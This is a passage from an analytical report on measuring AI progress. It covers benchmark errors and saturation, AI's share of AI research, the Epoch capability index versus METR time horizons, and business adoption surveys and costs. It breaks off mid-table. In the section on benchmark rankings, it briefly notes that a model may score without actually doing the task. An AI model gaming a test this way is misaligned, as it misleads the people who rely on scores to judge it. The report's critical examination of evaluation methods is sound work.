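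Tests can be too lenient as well as too strict. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of the original projects reviewed fixes that had passed the tests and would have rejected many of them.

The recommended replacement had similar problems. OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited that benchmark too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. A separate audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. If so, the highest score possible without cheating is between 76% and 85%, and the best models may already have reached it. If scores now level off because the remaining tasks are unsolvable, people could easily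 conclude that the models have reached their limit.

### Tests that run out

Even an error-free benchmark stops being useful for comparison when the best models answer nearly everything correctly. FrontierMath is a set of original problems written by mathematicians, some of which would take a specialist several days, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. According to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, the best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026. Between those dates, GPT-5 Pro scored 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

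Epoch AI changed the test during those 14 months. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) dates a major revision to 12 June 2026, after Epoch AI found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. It corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 43 of the original 50. The 5% and the 97.6% therefore come from different sets of problems.

The revision can explain only part of the rise. A score of 5% on the old set means two or three correct answers. If the best model of July 2025 had also solved all 12 corrected problems and been marked wrong only because of benchmark errors, it would have had at most 15 right out of 43, or 35%. Even on that generous assumption, the best score rose by more than 60 points.

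OpenAI's access to the questions is another reason for suspicion. The company funded FrontierMath and could see 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems used for testing before the revision, along with their solutions. Epoch AI held back the other 20. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't, the opposite of what one would expect if access had helped, though Epoch AI notes that the difference isn't statistically significant. The result is reassuring about GPT-5.4 Pro, but it doesn't show whether access helped Astra.

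A saturated score shows that a model has reached a certain level but not how far beyond it the model can go. On a test of 43 problems, the gap between 95% and 98% is a single problem. Harder tests can distinguish between abilities above that level. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and gave each AI a budget of $300 per problem. Astra scored 3%, though it had solved nearly all the problems on another FrontierMath test, so quoting only one of these results could mislead readers about AI's mathematical ability.

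### AI that works on AI

Developers also report how much of their own work AI does. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. Anthropic (2026) states in *When AI builds itself* that its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code it merged into its codebase in May 2026. Both figures are self-reported and measure volume, so a thousand lines of routine code count for more than the ten lines that make an experiment work.

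Anthropic has since introduced an index that covers research as well as code. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% six months earlier. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Yet Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration.

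The two findings are compatible. Suppose the 26% is a share of working time and Claude now does that part instantly. The other 74% takes as long as before, so research becomes 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to remove half of the work to double the pace. Similarly, if writing code used to take 30% of researchers' time, doing all of it instantly would make them about 1.4 times as fast, because they would still have to choose experiments, wait for results and check them.

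Limited computing power can also hold research back. In Douglas and Verstyuk's formula, with equal weight on compute and labour, a developer with a fixed stock of chips would need four times as much research labour to double its output.

This arithmetic assumes a fixed list of tasks. The speedup could be larger if AI ran extra projects in parallel, or smaller if it mostly did work that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do. The index would be a better guide to acceleration if Anthropic also published how the pace of research changed as Claude's share of the work rose. If Claude led 80% of the work and the pace still hadn't doubled, "leads" would probably mean much less than it seems to.

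### Guiding development and certifying readiness

Koyejo argues in *Compass and certificate* that people who call benchmarks broken and people who defend them often have different uses in mind. A score used as a compass guides development and only has to show whether the new version is better than the old one. If the score is instead used as a certificate that a system is ready for a particular job, the level of the score must mean something outside the test.

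Who is harmed by a misleading benchmark score depends on how the score is used. A developer who uses it to guide development may waste a training run, but if it gets an unready system approved for use in a hospital, patients suffer. A company can run a small trial before it commits, while regulators often have to decide before a system is in use. Developers also have a strong incentive to optimise for whatever test the rules name.

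Evidence from image recognition shows that a benchmark can rank models reliably even when its scores overstate their accuracy on new images. For years, researchers had tuned their models on the same ImageNet test images, so the scores might have reflected familiarity with those images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) evaluated models on a new test set, built by following the original procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11–14 percentage points, but the ranking hardly changed. The best model on the original test dropped from 82.9% to 72.2% and from first place to third. AlexNet, a much older model, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed in 64th place.

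Each extra point on the old test also went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. If newer models had improved mainly by fitting the old images, they should have gained less on new ones. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the drop to slightly harder images. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) support this explanation in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. They found that statistical bias in how the new images were matched to the old ones accounted for most of the drop, leaving only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained. The level of the original scores was therefore more reliable than it first appeared, though showing this required a careful reanalysis.

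In a recent parallel, correcting FrontierMath raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Faulty questions distort rankings less than scores because every model answers the same ones.

Benchmarks fall short of an ideal test, but without them developers would have to rely on impressions, anecdotes and slow trials with users. A benchmark lets thousands of researchers check the same thing cheaply and repeatedly. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) recounts how a speech-recognition benchmark funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency, helped that field in the 1980s. Researchers who had waited for infrequent evaluations could now test each idea and keep what worked. Even the speed at which models saturate new tests is partly a sign that the method works, because developers need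 a target they can measure.

Hardy and colleagues also interviewed 19 practitioners in September 2024: eight in research, eight in product development and three in policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models. One academic said his job would be impossible without benchmarks. Another interviewee said a drop in scores had led his team to find mistakes in a model before its release.

In research, beating the previous best score was often enough to count as progress. In product and policy work, a poor score could rule a model out, but a good one rarely settled whether to use it. One software developer said they had never seen anyone base a launch decision on a benchmark. Another engineer compared a score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but of little use for judging which of two people is healthier.

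The interviews fit Koyejo's distinction well, but they aren't independent support for it, because Koyejo also co-wrote the paper. The sample was small and entirely American, and the researchers recruited some participants through other participants. Rejecting a model because of a poor score is also risky. Anyone who had ruled out GPT-5.6 Sol because of its 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 would have been judging the harness as well as the model.

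The ImageNet retest was a mild test of whether rankings hold, because it used new images for the same task. Koyejo warns that rankings are much less reliable when some developers train for the test more than others do, or when a model finds a way to score without doing the task. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, a model may move up the ranking without being any better at programming if its developer's training data includes more of the published fixes. A benchmark used to rank models therefore needs regular checks against new problems, preferably ones that no developer has seen.

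Certificates exist for medical devices and aircraft, but Koyejo thinks nobody yet knows how to build a general one for open-ended AI systems. Benchmarks come closest to certificates when the test and the job are nearly the same. In Hardy and colleagues' interviews, developers of speech-recognition software were among the most satisfied with their benchmarks, which count the words a system gets wrong, because users want accurate transcripts. Even so, one of these developers said that ideally a speaker of each language would spend a couple of hours trying to make the model fail.

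## Can AI capability be put on one scale?

The best models nearly mastered FrontierMath Tier 4 in 14 months, so comparing GPT-4 with GPT-6 Astra requires a scale that outlasts any single test. Two such scales are in wide use, Epoch AI's ECI and METR's time horizon. Although almost the same formula produces both, ECI has risen in a nearly straight line since 2024 while the time horizon has doubled every few months, so AI progress looks steady on one chart and explosive on the other.

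### How Epoch AI builds its index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the ECI. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows this rule:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both measured on the same scale. The slope α sets how steeply the score rises as capability passes difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, C − D is zero and the score is 50%.

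On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 scores 50%, one at 160 scores 73%, one at 170 scores 88%, and one at 180 scores 95%. With each ten-point step in capability, the gain in score shrinks, from 23 percentage points to 15 and then 7, which is how the formula represents saturation. With a slope of 0.3, the model at 160 would already score 95%, so the benchmark would only distinguish between models with capabilities close to 150.

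Nobody can observe C, D or α, so Ho and colleagues estimated them from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, by finding the values that reproduced those scores with the smallest squared errors. The models don't all need scores on the same benchmarks. A middling model that shares one benchmark with an old model and another with a new model links the two.

The scores are only relative, so someone has to choose the zero and the unit. Adding 10 to every C and D leaves the differences between them unchanged, and doubling every C and D while halving every α leaves the predictions unchanged. GPT-5 scores 2.65 on the paper's scale, which sets zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy language test, and 150 on the public index. Epoch AI refits all the values when new results arrive, so a model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has retested it.

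A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to receive an ECI score. Some of those results come from developers, who may have picked the most favourable ones, so Epoch AI also uses results from its own tests and independent leaderboards. It has no similar way to correct for developers training towards particular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that this is more common among open-weight models, which anyone can download, so they may trail the best closed models by more than the index shows.

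### How METR measures a time horizon

The time horizon comes from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and ran AI models on the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve:

P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

P is the probability that the model completes a task, t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the model's time horizon. α determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the model succeeds half the time.

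Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and an α of 0.6 per doubling of task length. It completes 77% of one-hour tasks and 35% of eight-hour tasks. It reaches 80% on tasks of about 48 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page on which it publishes new measurements, gives horizons for both 50% and 80% success. The model may finish a task that takes a person four hours in ten minutes, and its horizon doesn't show how long anyone could leave it unattended.

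### One formula, two curves

Replacing log h with C and log t with D turns METR's formula into Epoch AI's. The main difference is that Epoch AI infers difficulty from models' scores, while METR measures it by how long people take. The slope also varies by benchmark in Epoch AI's formula and by model in METR's.

The charts look so different because Epoch AI reports C, which corresponds to log h, while METR reports h itself. If C rises by the same amount every year, forming a straight line on Epoch AI's chart, h is multiplied by the same factor every year. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the ECI launched. At that rate, the ECI's current rise of 14 points a year equals 2.8 doublings, or a sevenfold yearly increase in the time horizon, with a doubling every 4.3 months.

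METR's doubling times depend heavily on the starting date. In the January 2026 update of its task suite, METR (2026) put the doubling time at about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the newest figure as about 3.6 months (110 days), citing a report by The Information on METR's November 2026 update.

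### How well the rankings agree

A single scale only makes sense if models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI checked this with rank correlations, which equal 1 if two benchmarks put models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Across 17 benchmarks, the median correlation between pairs was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. (The notes on method give 15 benchmarks and reverse the last two figures, presumably by mistake.)

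The drop from 0.79 to 0.68 is small, so a model's rank in mathematics is a fairly good guide to its rank in coding. The benchmarks' median correlation with the ECI was higher, at 0.90, but a high correlation is almost guaranteed because the ECI is calculated from those benchmarks.

Some of this agreement comes from comparing models of very different ages. Among children between 5 and 15, shoe size correlates strongly with reading ability because both increase with age, and the correlation would mostly disappear in a class of ten-year-olds. Similarly, METR's results in Epoch AI's data run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank them correctly. Epoch AI acknowledges this problem. A buyer choosing between two models released last month should expect benchmarks to agree much less often than 0.73 suggests.

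Models also have specialities. Claude models do better on SWE-bench Verified than Ho and colleagues' formula predicts, and several do worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Google's Gemini models show the opposite pattern. A separate analysis that Ho and colleagues cite found a second dimension in benchmark results, named "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, so a model can have a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155.

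Work that few benchmarks include poses a harder problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's latest results, which cover longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Grading an argument takes a person far less than a week, so if the same models can complete week-long programming tasks, human time is a poor measure of difficulty for tasks that depend on judgement.

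### Converting points into hours

Ho and colleagues tested how closely the two scales match. They used about 60% of the models METR had measured to fit a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, and checked it on the rest. The result, with the horizon in minutes, was:

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

C is capability on the paper's original scale, where GPT-5 scores 2.65 rather than 150. The formula gives 181 minutes for GPT-5 and 3.8 minutes for GPT-4 (C = 1.60), both close to METR's measurements.

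The fit has an R² of 0.85, so capability accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Single benchmarks usually did worse, with a median R² of 0.62 among the 18 with enough data. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models, a straight line can fit well by luck. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², so its predictions were worse than guessing the average for every model. That is surprising for a coding benchmark, since METR's tasks are mostly about software. It supports the idea that combining tests removes some of their individual quirks.

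The formula can also be used to check the five-point rule, since it implies that the horizon doubles with every 0.188-unit increase in C. The public index rescales C so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart, but the paper lists two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 1.81 and 1.97. A doubling therefore corresponds to 4.5 or 5.5 points, depending on which version is the anchor, so five is a fair round number.

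The table applies the rule to other models, starting from GPT-5. The ECI scores are Epoch AI's. All the horizons are originally from METR, but those for GPT-4, o1 and Claude Opus 4.6 come via Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and Astra's comes via Faisal.

| Model | ECI | Horizon by the five-point rule | METR's 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 8 minutes | 4 minutes |
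| o1 (December 2024) | 142 | 71 minutes | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150 | starting point | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 155.6 | 7.8 hours | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 167 | 38 hours | about a work week |

For Opus 4.6, the rule predicts a horizon of 214 × 2^(5.6/5), or about 465 minutes. METR measured a horizon about 50% longer. The actual gap may be larger, because GPT-5's 214-minute horizon predates a March 2026 correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Lowering GPT-5's horizon by 20% would reduce the prediction for Opus 4.6 to about 372 minutes, roughly half of what METR measured.

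An error of that size equals only three to five ECI points, or three to four months of progress at the current rate, though it sounds serious in hours. It is also smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate. Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. That 13-fold range corresponds to almost 19 ECI points, or well over a year of progress.

The interval is so wide because METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite. Few tasks were left to show where its ability ended. By May 2026, METR was calling any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks. The 38-hour figure for Astra was therefore a prediction that METR couldn't properly check until it added harder tasks.

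Its November update seems to match the prediction, if "about a work week" means 40 hours. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the figure is rounded and second-hand, and the human times for the longest new tasks are estimates. An equally reasonable rule would have missed, predicting 59 hours for Astra. That rule uses the rate between GPT-4 and GPT-5, when the horizon doubled about 5.7 times while the ECI rose by 24 points, or 4.2 points per doubling.

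The ECI predicts the time horizon, usually to within a factor of two. But the relationship between the two changes as models and tasks change, so there is no fixed formula for converting one to the other, as there is for Fahrenheit and Celsius.

### How reliable the hours are

METR's time horizons depend on how long its human testers took, and Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of people. The times do vary greatly with who does the work. On tasks taken from METR's code, METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as its testers.

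This affects the level of the horizon much more than its growth. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every log t is too high by the same constant, and so is every log h. Every horizon is then also twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time stays the same.

In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data under different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28–47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Giving harder tasks to stronger testers could still distort the trend. If METR did this, the long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical expert, and growth would be faster than METR's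 chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

Replacing some of the tasks hasn't changed METR's estimates much so far. When METR moved to its current task suite in January 2026, it re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models, and the new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals.

Changing the test conditions matters far more. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures what models can do when they have to answer immediately, without writing out intermediate reasoning. Across 43 benchmarks, GPT-5.5's 50% horizon was about three minutes, and the horizon for frontier models had doubled roughly once a year since 2019. METR's series is also in human minutes, but it grows about tenfold a year. An AI time horizon is therefore meaningful only for specified tasks and test conditions.

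OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often its coding agents complete real research tasks at the company on their own. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Putting those rates into METR's formula, with each group at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon therefore doubled roughly every five months, which is close to METR's pace, but 2.2 hours is a small fraction of a work week.

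At 80% reliability, however, the same calculation gives about a quarter of an hour in both months, because success on long tasks improved while the curve became flatter. Two points per month are weak evidence for extrapolating to such short tasks, and OpenAI's staff may have handed over harder work as the agents improved. But Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. People who expect exponential growth to carry over to real work have to specify the success rate they need.

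### Are the steps equal?

Epoch AI says the steps of the ECI are equal, which would make it an interval scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has "no good y-axis". He thinks the existing scales put models in roughly the right order, but that none of them can show how much better one model is than another.

The logistic function determines how the ECI spaces models. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability, and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. This spacing follows from the curve that Ho and colleagues chose rather than from a finding about AI, and other S-shaped curves could fit the scores about as well while spacing the models differently. Lewis considers this a minor problem by itself, because a different curve would hardly change the overall picture. The models' ranks correlate with their ECI scores at about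 0.97.

A bit of algebra reveals a larger freedom. Define E as e^C and F as e^D. Then:

σ(α(C − D)) = E^α / (E^α + F^α)

C and E predict exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark, so no test result could favour C over E as the true measure of capability. But if C rises in a straight line, E rises exponentially. METR's horizon h is like E, and its logarithm is like C. Epoch AI's data therefore can't show whether AI capability is growing linearly or exponentially, however many models and benchmarks are added.

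Other considerations might favour one version of the scale. Lewis points out that METR estimates a time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to time horizon, the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5, which few people who have used both models would accept.

He also suggests that the exponential growth in time horizons may come from how long tasks take people, rather than from AI. The time a person needs tends to rise steeply as a task gets harder for them. A fluent reader of Spanish might read a page of Cervantes in three minutes, while a beginner with a dictionary needs five hours, but it would be odd to say the fluent reader is a hundred times as good at languages. If human times grow exponentially with difficulty, a model that improves steadily will have an exponentially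 growing time horizon.

This is a good argument against treating hours as units of intelligence, but it matters less to people who care about the hours themselves. A manager who wants to give a model a two-day job needs to know whether it can do two-day jobs, and a logarithm doesn't help with that. For economic questions, Lewis himself thinks money is the least bad unit.

The ECI is still useful for ranking models and for predicting a new model's score on a test it hasn't yet taken. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' predictions had an average R² of 0.81. Neither use requires equal steps on the scale, but a claim such as "progress this year was twice as large as last year" does, and it needs support from outside the index.

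### Did progress speed up in 2024?

AI progress accelerated in 2024 on both the paper's scale and METR's. On the paper's scale, the best models' capability rose by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 afterwards. The conversion formula converts this to a fall in doubling time from 6.4 months to 3.3. METR's original data suggested a fall from about seven months to four. This agreement looks like strong confirmation of the acceleration, and the arrival of reasoning models is an obvious cause.

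Lewis offers another explanation, that the bend in both scales is an artifact of how benchmarks are designed. Benchmark writers want to separate the best models of their day, so they change the tests as the models change. From 2024 onwards, many new benchmarks tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest.

Suppose models gain 10 points in reasoning and 2 in general knowledge every year. An index that weights the two equally rises by 6 points a year. If new benchmarks then shift the weights to 80% reasoning and 20% knowledge, the index rises by 8.4 points a year. Progress appears to speed up by 40%, although the models are improving at the same rate as before.

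METR's suite could have a similar kink. Roughly the easiest quarter of its tasks are very short software actions, and most of the rest are longer, multi-step tasks. Small gains in per-step reliability raise success rates more on long tasks. A model that completes each step 95% of the time finishes a 20-step task 36% of the time, while one that completes each step 97% of the time finishes it 54% of the time. Progress on METR's chart speeds up at about the point where models have mastered the short actions and further gains come from the longer tasks.

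Lewis has some evidence for this. By his calculation, benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. He also found that counting Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks as successes lowers its time horizon by about a quarter. Better results should not lower a model's score, but they could if one curve is being fitted to two kinds of task. He calls the case for a shared artefact far from conclusive.

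Epoch AI looked for the acceleration in three other measures and found it in METR's horizons and a set of mathematics benchmarks, but not in WeirdML, a test of machine-learning problems. The first two are weaker evidence than they seem, because METR's chart may have the same flaw and most of the mathematics tests are recent. WeirdML avoids the problem of changing tests, and its result favours Lewis, though a single benchmark could easily miss a real change.

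Ho and colleagues also tested their method on simulated data. It could detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months, but it also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of cases, on average, when the simulated pace didn't change. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a positive result would raise the probability of one from 50% to only about 72%. The 2024 change didn't quite reach the paper's threshold of a doubling. The simulations also don't resolve Lewis's objection, because their invented benchmarks follow the logistic formula and become harder at a constant rate, and he doubts that real benchmarks do.

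Both explanations can be partly true. Reasoning models got much better at mathematics and code, and newer tests probably made their overall improvement look larger than it was. "Models improved faster at reasoning" is a safer description of 2024 than "AI progress doubled". Someone could test the stronger claim by giving models from 2022 to 2026 the same broad set of tasks, chosen without regard to what any of them are good at, though many of the older models are no longer available.

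### A second acceleration?

A newer claim is based on the same kind of scale, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. As of September 2026, Anthropic had found no sustained twofold acceleration in its research. On 5 November, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at the company, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises. Anthropic's models' scores on the scale have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

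The estimate depends on models the public can't use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that a single jump with Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace, could also explain the data from released models alone. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that explanation. Epoch AI's index, which uses public results, still shows a straight line.

OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a much smaller change than Anthropic's. According to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), it has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, 17% faster than the 14 points a year on Epoch AI's public index. Anthropic's models have nearly doubled their earlier pace. Each company tracks its own models with its own version of the index, so both figures could be correct. If the companies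 published their unreleased models' scores on each benchmark, Epoch AI could put all the models on the same scale, and outsiders could see how much of the difference is real.

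## What do organisations that use AI measure?

A hospital deciding whether to renew its AI subscriptions can measure whether its staff use AI, how intensively they use it, what it costs, and what it brings in. A capability index would be of little use for this decision. Adoption, intensity of use and costs have risen since 2025 almost everywhere they have been measured, but the evidence about what AI brings in is much weaker.

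### Whether firms use AI

The Census Bureau sends its survey to 200,000 of 1.2 million businesses each fortnight, and each business answers once every twelve weeks, according to Willison. In September 2023, 3.7% of firms said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. The share was 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 and 10% in September 2025, according to EIG, an American think tank. Under the broader wording the Bureau introduced in November 2025, it was 17.3%.

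If the two series were joined, AI use would appear to jump by 73% in two months. At the pace of the previous 20 months, it would have risen by about half a percentage point in that time, so nearly seven of the 7.3 points probably came from the change in wording. In *Firms using AI*, Poleg avoids this mistake by plotting two separate lines with a break between them.

The Bureau had good reasons to change the question. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the Bureau's account of interviews in which some firms first answered no, although they used AI for hiring, accounting or project management. But a Census economist told Ramp that they had opposed the change because the Bureau would lose its record of growth since 2023. Survey organisations can limit this loss by giving each wording to a random half of the sample for a few months and using the results to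 convert one series into the other.

On the broader question, the share of firms using AI rose from about 18% at the turn of the year to about 22% in July 2026 and 25.0% in the two weeks to 1 November. Firms' plans predicted the summer 2026 figures well, and they had also been accurate under the old question. At the start of 2025, around 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June about that share were using it (Federal Reserve, 2026).

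When the Bureau renamed AI "Super Intelligence" in October, the published share of firms using it fell only slightly, from 24.6% to 24.2%. According to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*, the share that didn't know rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, and the share answering no fell from 65.8% to 61.9%. Among firms that answered yes or no, use therefore rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. The Bureau hasn't explained the rise in uncertain answers, and a single round can't show that the new name caused it. If all the uncertain firms use AI without knowing it, perhaps inside their accounting software, the true share in that round was 38%.

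Other surveys give much higher figures for small businesses. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports 86% among alumni of a Goldman Sachs programme for small businesses, and Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* gives 66% from a US Chamber of Commerce survey. In the Census data, adoption in October was between 21% and 24% in every size class below 50 employees. Owners who sign up for a business programme are probably quicker than most to try new tools.

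Survey results also depend on how the question is asked. Yotzov and colleagues gave executives a list of technologies that included image processing, robotics and autonomous vehicles, and counted a firm as a user if it ticked any of them. This produced their figure of 69%, although only 41% ticked the most common answer, generating text with language models. A list also reminds people of uses they would forget if asked only whether they used AI.

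These surveys agree much better about growth than about levels:

| Survey | Earlier share | Later share | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, US firms | 17.3% (November 2025) | 25.0% (November 2026) | 7.7 points |
| US Chamber of Commerce, small businesses | 58% (2025) | 66% (2026) | 8 points |
| Goldman Sachs alumni | 77% (2025) | 86% (2026) | 9 points |
| UK firms in Yotzov and colleagues' survey | 61% (early 2025) | 71% (winter 2025–26) | 10 points |

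The match is partly luck, since the periods differ and a survey figure that starts at 77% has little room to rise. Still, any of the four can show whether adoption is rising, as long as the start and end figures come from the same one.

### How intensively they use it

The Census survey counts a firm as an AI user whether one employee drafts one email with a chatbot or the firm runs its call centre on AI. Surveys of individuals suggest that light use is common. According to Nairametrics' *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (2026), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) found that 60–75% of adults in most of the countries it covers use generative AI at least occasionally, but fewer than 10% use it for work every day.

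The best-known figure for intensity is the hour and a half a week that executives reported to Yotzov and colleagues between November 2025 and January 2026. It describes the executives' own use, not that of their staff, although American employees who answered the same question averaged a similar 1.8 hours. It is also an estimate from four answer bands:

| Weekly use | Share of executives |
|---|---|
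| None | 28% |
| Up to 1 hour | 41% |
| 1 to 5 hours | 24% |
| More than 5 hours | 7% |

To get an average, the researchers had to assign a number of hours to each band. If the two middle bands count as half an hour and three hours, the top band has to count as about eight hours for the average to be 1.5. If executives in the top band spent 20 hours a week with AI, the average would be 2.3. The finding that most executives use AI very little is therefore reliable, but the average depends on a guess about the 7% in the top band. The trend is easier to trust because the bands stayed the same. In the UK, average use rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours in less than a year.

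Firms that want a finer measure can use software logs, which record tokens, log-ins and prompts. Token counts, as shown earlier, rise when an agent wastes 40 turns on its own mistakes. Log-in counts include someone who opens a chatbot every morning out of habit, but may miss automated systems such as a program that processes 10,000 invoices overnight. Prompt counts are also unreliable, because a beginner may need ten prompts for a task that a skilled user completes with one.

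Counts of AI use become worse measures when managers reward them. TechRadar's *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day* describes performance reviews that now assess employees' prompts and how well they worked. Judging the results is sensible, but if a manager only counts prompts, employees have a reason to write more of them, even if the extra prompts don't help.

Time spent with AI is also a poor sign of time saved. TechRadar's *'The goal can't simply be AI usage'* reports that ActivTrak, which analyses digital work activity, tracked more than 9,000 employees at 467 companies. AI users' workdays spanned 8.4 to 9.1 hours, compared with 7.6 for non-users. This doesn't show that AI lengthens the day, because people with too much to do may be the first to try it, and software engineers were among the heaviest users. Comparing the same employees' workdays before and after they started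 using AI would be a better test.

### What it costs

*How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey that asked US executives what their firms had spent on AI in 2025 and would spend in 2026. The average was $1,358 per employee for 2025 and $2,068 for 2026. Both figures include hardware, training and IT support as well as software and subscriptions, so they cover more than what firms pay AI companies. An article published by RIETI, a Japanese research institute, reports that subscriptions, services and similar purchases make up 65% of AI spending at smaller firms and 54% at large ones.

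Few firms expected to spend close to the average. More than half of the executives expected to spend no more than $200 per employee in 2026, while the top tenth expected to spend at least $2,800. Barrero and colleagues also capped the most extreme answers. Without the cap, the average for 2026 would be $3,108 per employee. They multiplied the capped average by the number of private-sector employees to estimate total spending of $280 billion. Without the cap, the total would be about $420 billion. The cap limits the effect of typing errors and exaggerated answers, but if the extreme answers are accurate, it leaves about a third of the spending out of the estimate.

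The price of AI is hard to track because providers charge per token, while firms want completed tasks. Suppose the token price halves, but a newer model uses three times as many tokens per attempt because it reasons at length and checks its work. Each attempt then costs 50% more, even though the listed price has fallen.

Whether the buyer is worse off depends on how often the model succeeds and what it costs to check the result:

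cost per completed task = (token cost per attempt + checking cost per attempt) ÷ success rate

The formula assumes that someone checks every attempt and that the firm repeats failed ones until the model succeeds. With invented figures:

| | Older model | Newer model |
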